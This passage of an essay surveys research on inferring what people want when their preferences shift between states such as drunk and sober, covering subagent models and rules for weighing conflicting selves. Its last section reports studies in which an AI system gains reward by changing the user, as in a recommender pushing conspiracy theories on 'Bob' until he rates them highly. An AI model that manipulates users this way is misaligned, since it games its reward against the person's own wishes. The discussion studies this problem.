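This works only if the observer has some evidence of her state. With one choice a night and no bar bill, a two-state model also predicts a taxi 61% of the time, so it does no better than the fixed function. The observer needs either outside evidence or several correlated choices per evening, such as ordering a sixth drink and then refusing the taxi.

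*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents a method of this kind that also accounts for what has happened so far in an episode. It was tested on a simulated traveller who heads for a goal but may give up after hitting barriers. Each barrier adds 15 percentage points to the chance of giving up, to a maximum of 90%. The method tracked this growing frustration from the traveller's movements. Compared with a method with one fixed goal, it was more accurate in estimating what the traveller wanted after giving up (an error of 5.6 against 6.7) but slightly less accurate on the original goal (2.4 against 2.1).

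They also used records of ten thirsty mice exploring a dark labyrinth with water at one point. With one goal, the model gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 42%. With three goals, which looked like seeking water, going home and exploring, this rose to 52%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, an earlier paper by Ke, Wu and colleagues, had found similar goals in the same mice using a different method.

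The fit kept improving as the researchers added goals, reaching 59% with six. They chose three partly because they could interpret three, so the data alone didn't determine the number. When they applied the method to people steering a robot arm, it separated approaching an object, gripping it, carrying it and idling. Someone who does all four is still one agent. A hidden-state model can show when a person's goals change, but we can't count agents by counting the goals in it.

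### Temptation and false beliefs

An observer can predict what people do and still be wrong about what they value. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and wrongly infer that he is happy with it.

Their program compares many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future, and whether they foresee their own impatience. It then calculates how likely each would be to do what the observed person did.

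In one example, a person walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. On another day she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop and eats at the café. She may have been avoiding temptation, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Over three days she eats doughnuts twice and at the café once. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts, while a model that includes it gives a 59% chance that she prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% chose the café, which is too close to half to show that most people reason this way.

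In this program, temptation comes from being near the shop, so the program would need another variable to model the effects of drinking. It also assumes that a person's real preference is the one she would have without discounting. Her route through town doesn't establish that assumption, though it may well be right about doughnuts.

### The same behaviour, opposite wants

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observers always need an assumption beyond the behaviour itself to infer what a person wants. It explains behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's faults. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

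So the woman might want exactly what she does on every occasion and be perfectly rational. She might want nothing and act from fixed habits. Or she might always do the opposite of what she wants. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, the absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be, since each needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. They argue that a believable account needs a longer program because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is. Reversing both her wants and her planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to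 determine whether she wants to survive the drive home.

An appendix to the paper describes a person with a switch that changes how she behaves. The switch is meant to represent manipulation, including by drug injections, but the same analysis applies to drinking. If we assume she is rational when sober, three explanations of her drunk behaviour remain.

| What she wants when drunk | How she pursues it when drunk |
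|---|---|
| Something different | Rationally |
| Something different | Not at all, but by luck her actions are the right ones |
| The same as when sober | Not at all, so she fails to get it |

If she were rationally pursuing the same wants, she would take the taxi, so her behaviour rules out the fourth combination. The top row corresponds to a state-dependent utility function. The bottom row is close to Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 model, in which cues trigger mistakes.

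This complicates the earlier test of reminding the woman of the crash and seeing whether she changes her mind. Her response is more behaviour, and for any set of wants, some planner would produce it. To conclude that she cared about crashing all along, we have to assume that true and relevant reminders usually help people get what they want. Hardly anyone would reject that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and think people must share many of them because we often agree about who is being irrational. Despite their result, we can still hope to infer what a drunk person wants, but we should state which assumption we use to separate her wants from her faults.

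Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. If we could see that she was calculating from the cards, we would know that she wants his money. Similarly, it would help to know whether the danger of a crash plays any part in the woman's decision at midnight. But to find that out from her brain, we would first have to know which brain activity represents a crash.

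### Committees and people who take turns

If several agents share a person, an observer also needs to know how they reach decisions. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines someone who, when offered a swap between pepperoni and mushroom pizza, keeps whichever one she already has. A small bribe wouldn't change her mind, so she isn't indifferent. Her preferences are incomplete because she doesn't rank the two pizzas, and no ordinary utility function describes them. But nobody can drain her money by trading with her, because she never trades in a circle.

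A committee would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushrooms, and either could veto a swap. Wentworth argues that this kind of committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. He suggests that human minds are probably closer to several negotiating agents than to one.

He changed his mind about part of this after the researcher Nate Soares objected. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) explains why, with the example of two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change.

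| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Worth to John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose John agrees to some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to equally many from anchovy to pepperoni. For each pair of swaps, David gains 2 from the first and loses 1 from the second, while John loses 1 from the first and gains 2 from the second. Both are better off, because they eat pepperoni more often, mushroom less often and anchovy as often as before.

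If the members keep making such deals until none are left, the committee behaves like a single agent with a complete ranking. Wentworth and his co-author acknowledge gaps in the argument. For instance, the friends need similar beliefs about which pizzas people will offer them, and they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Neither version fits the woman at the bar very well, because her sober and drunk selves take turns instead of voting. If both had a veto, the sober self would block taking her keys out of the safe and the drunk self would block putting them in, so the keys would stay where they were and she would never pay for both. Her selves also can't meet to sign a contract, though outsiders can sometimes enforce one, as courts do with self-binding directives. A committee better describes someone who wants a drink and refuses it at the same moment.

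Kaj Sotala, whose essays describe the mind as a collection of subagents, suggests that people keep bad habits because some parts of the mind remain unconvinced that a change would be good. Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, argues that agents of any size can be coalitions of smaller ones. He points out that adding up what the parts want gives each part a reason to exaggerate. Both accounts suit lasting inner conflicts better than a change that wears off within hours.

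Priorities can also shift without any coalition. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, gave a simulated explorer three goals: achieving things, keeping its battery charged and staying safe. One network had already learned how to act under any weighting of these goals. A second network then learned which weights to use in each situation, with survival as its only reward. It learned to put energy first early on, then achievement once there was no more energy to collect. The explorer survived better than versions with fixed weights.

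An observer who saw only part of one agent's behaviour might think that different agents were taking over, even if the changes all served one goal. Hunger and fear may often cause changes of this kind in people. Drunkenness is less likely to, since alcohol changes people's priorities whether or not that helps them survive.

### Whose preferences should count?

Once an observer has correctly worked out what the woman wants in each state, they could use at least four rules to decide what to do when those wants conflict. It helps to test the rules on other people too. A depressed man turns down invitations he would accept if he were well. A shy woman fears saying something stupid, but after two glasses of wine she talks easily and likes herself better.

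| Rule | The woman wants to drive home | The man turns down his friends | The shy woman wants a second glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cold self decides | She should take the taxi | Unclear, as he may be calm | Unclear, as she is afraid when sober |
| Only preferences shared by all states count | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Add up the selves, with weights | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
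| The later or better-informed judgement decides | Probably the taxi | Probably accept, if he recovers | Probably drink it, if she is glad the next day |

The woman's friends don't need a theory of the self to justify taking her car keys, because she could kill someone else if she drove. The rules matter more when only she will bear the consequences, for example when she wants five more drinks and a taxi.

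People can usually think more clearly when they are sober and calm, which is a reason to let this "cold" self decide, but the cold self can also be wrong. A doctor who always trusted it would refuse pain relief to the women in Loewenstein's example who decided against it beforehand and changed their minds in labour. Strong feeling can also reveal what matters to someone, as in Frankfurt's example of the mother who can't bring herself to sign the adoption papers.

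It can also be hard to say which self is cold. The depressed man may feel flat and tired, with no strong emotion, yet his friends distrust his judgement in that state. The shy woman is sober but frightened, so drinking may take her out of one hot state and into another. A controlling relative could also abuse the distinction by dismissing any objection as the hot self talking.

**Only shared preferences count.** In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In the made-up numbers from the start, the taxi is worth 10 to the woman when sober and 3 when drunk. If a night bus is worth 6 and 2, the taxi is better by this standard. But the extra drinks followed by the car are worth 0 and 8, so she prefers the taxi when sober and the drinks and car when drunk.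 The rule can't rank two options when her preference between them reverses like this.

Bernheim and Rangel also let an observer set aside a choice if separate evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. If the woman can't grasp at midnight how likely a crash is, the observer can ignore her choice of the car and rank the taxi higher. If she understands the danger and still prefers the car, her choice counts and the rule doesn't rank the two options. For the depressed man, having no ranking in effect favors staying at home, because that is what happens if nobody acts.

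In a 2019 book, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that a person should choose by a weighted sum of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. If the woman's sober and drunk selves get equal weight, the taxi scores (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 and the car scores (0 + 8)/2 = 4. The taxi scores higher as long as the sober self gets more than a third of the weight.

The two selves' utilities don't share a unit. We could double all the drunk self's utilities without changing her choices, but the taxi and the car would then tie at 8. If we tripled her utilities instead, the car would win by 12 to 9.5. An observer therefore needs something other than her choices to set the scale.

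The weights are just as hard to set. Weighting each self by how long it lasts seems fair and makes the drunk self count for little, but if the man is depressed for ten months of the year, it gives his depressed self five sixths of the weight. Most people would think that a long illness makes it more urgent to help him get well, not that the preferences he has while depressed should count for more.

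**The later or better-informed judgement decides.** The shy woman has experienced the party with and without the wine. If she is still glad the next day that she had the second glass, an observer has good reason to respect her choice, although she may have overlooked longer-term effects, such as coming to need wine to talk to anyone. This seems the best of the four rules for her, because it doesn't favour her sober judgement just because she was sober.

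A person's later judgement isn't always better informed. Once a state has passed, people underestimate how strongly it affected them, and a man who has recovered from depression may forget how bad it was. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements change between sessions, and argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from deliberation, and may ignore others. To apply this, an observer has to know why the person's judgement changed, and can't tell that from the choices alone. Even more information won't settle every conflict, since a person can accept the same facts in both states and still care about different things in each.

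### When the helper can change the person

These rules all assume that the helper doesn't change the woman's preferences. But a bartender who wants a satisfied customer can either serve what she likes or keep pouring until she is easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for AI systems. It models a person as having a cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, that changes over time and can be affected by the system's actions.

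In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate them at −100, but after seeing them once he would rate more of them at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round, three rounds of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over three or more rounds, its best policy is always to influence him, although he didn't want this at the start.

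Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences change.

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self, for its own moment | The system can gain by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The last self, for the whole period | The system can manipulate earlier selves freely |
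| Initial reward | The first self, for the whole period | It can lock in wants that the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person improve on those selves |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each self, but the system may not alter how the person's preferences develop | There may be almost nothing useful it can do |
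| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | Tricks that pay off at once, like clickbait, still work |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer treats as correct | Someone has to decide which |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often only doing nothing passes |

Always trusting the cold self applies the privileged-reward rule described earlier, and always trusting the person's judgment the morning after is close to the final-reward rule. The final-reward rule is especially dangerous for a system that can influence people, because it can earn approval by changing the person who gives it.

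Serving the first self doesn't stop a system from influencing the person either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet, and he comes to hate it. The system then keeps him there because his first self would have approved, even though his later self rates each round at −10.

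Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every possible self expects to do at least as well as it would without the system. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any self without making another worse off. Suppose that without help the woman will have her extra drinks and drive, which is worth 0 to her sober self and 8 to her drunk self. A system that follows ParetoUD can't send her home in the taxi, because her drunk self would drop from 8 to 3. But it could book someone to drive her home in her own car after the last round, if that were worth 7 to her sober self and 9 to her drunk self. It seems sensible for any helper to look for such an option first, though there won't always be one. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

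Including the cognitive state in the description of the world, as u(x, s) does, records how each self rates an outcome but doesn't settle whose rating counts. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same influence can look good or bad depending on the story, even when the ratings don't change. Suppose a friend can offer wine to either of two women, one who is shy and one who is trying to quit drinking. Both would refuse it sober and be glad of it afterwards. The friend might be helping the first woman and exploiting the second. Their ratings could be the same, so whoever judges the friend has to know more about the women's lives.

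The examples in that paper are tiny, and in them the system already knows every self's preferences and how its own actions would change them. A real system would have to learn all this from behaviour, so it would still face the problems of inference.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies people whose clicks don't reflect their real interests and who are trying to steer an algorithm that learns from those clicks. They succeed only if their reflective side looks far enough ahead, though being able to signal what they want with a little extra effort can make this easier. That is discouraging for people who mostly use such a system late at night, when they are drunk or tired and least likely to plan ahead. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether an AI companion should satisfy a user's immediate preferences or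 challenge them for the user's long-term benefit, and treats this as an open dilemma. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personalised assistants for typically treating the preferences they currently infer as a fixed target.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping a system's influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the system and under some baseline, then limiting both the total difference and the change in any one step. This cap would stop a system from transforming someone in an evening, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which self is right. But it limits good changes as well as bad ones. If a therapy program helped the depressed man recover quickly, his preferences would change a lot in a short time, and a strict cap would slow the program down. To make an exception for him, the designers would have to judge that his preferences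 when well deserve more weight than his preferences now.
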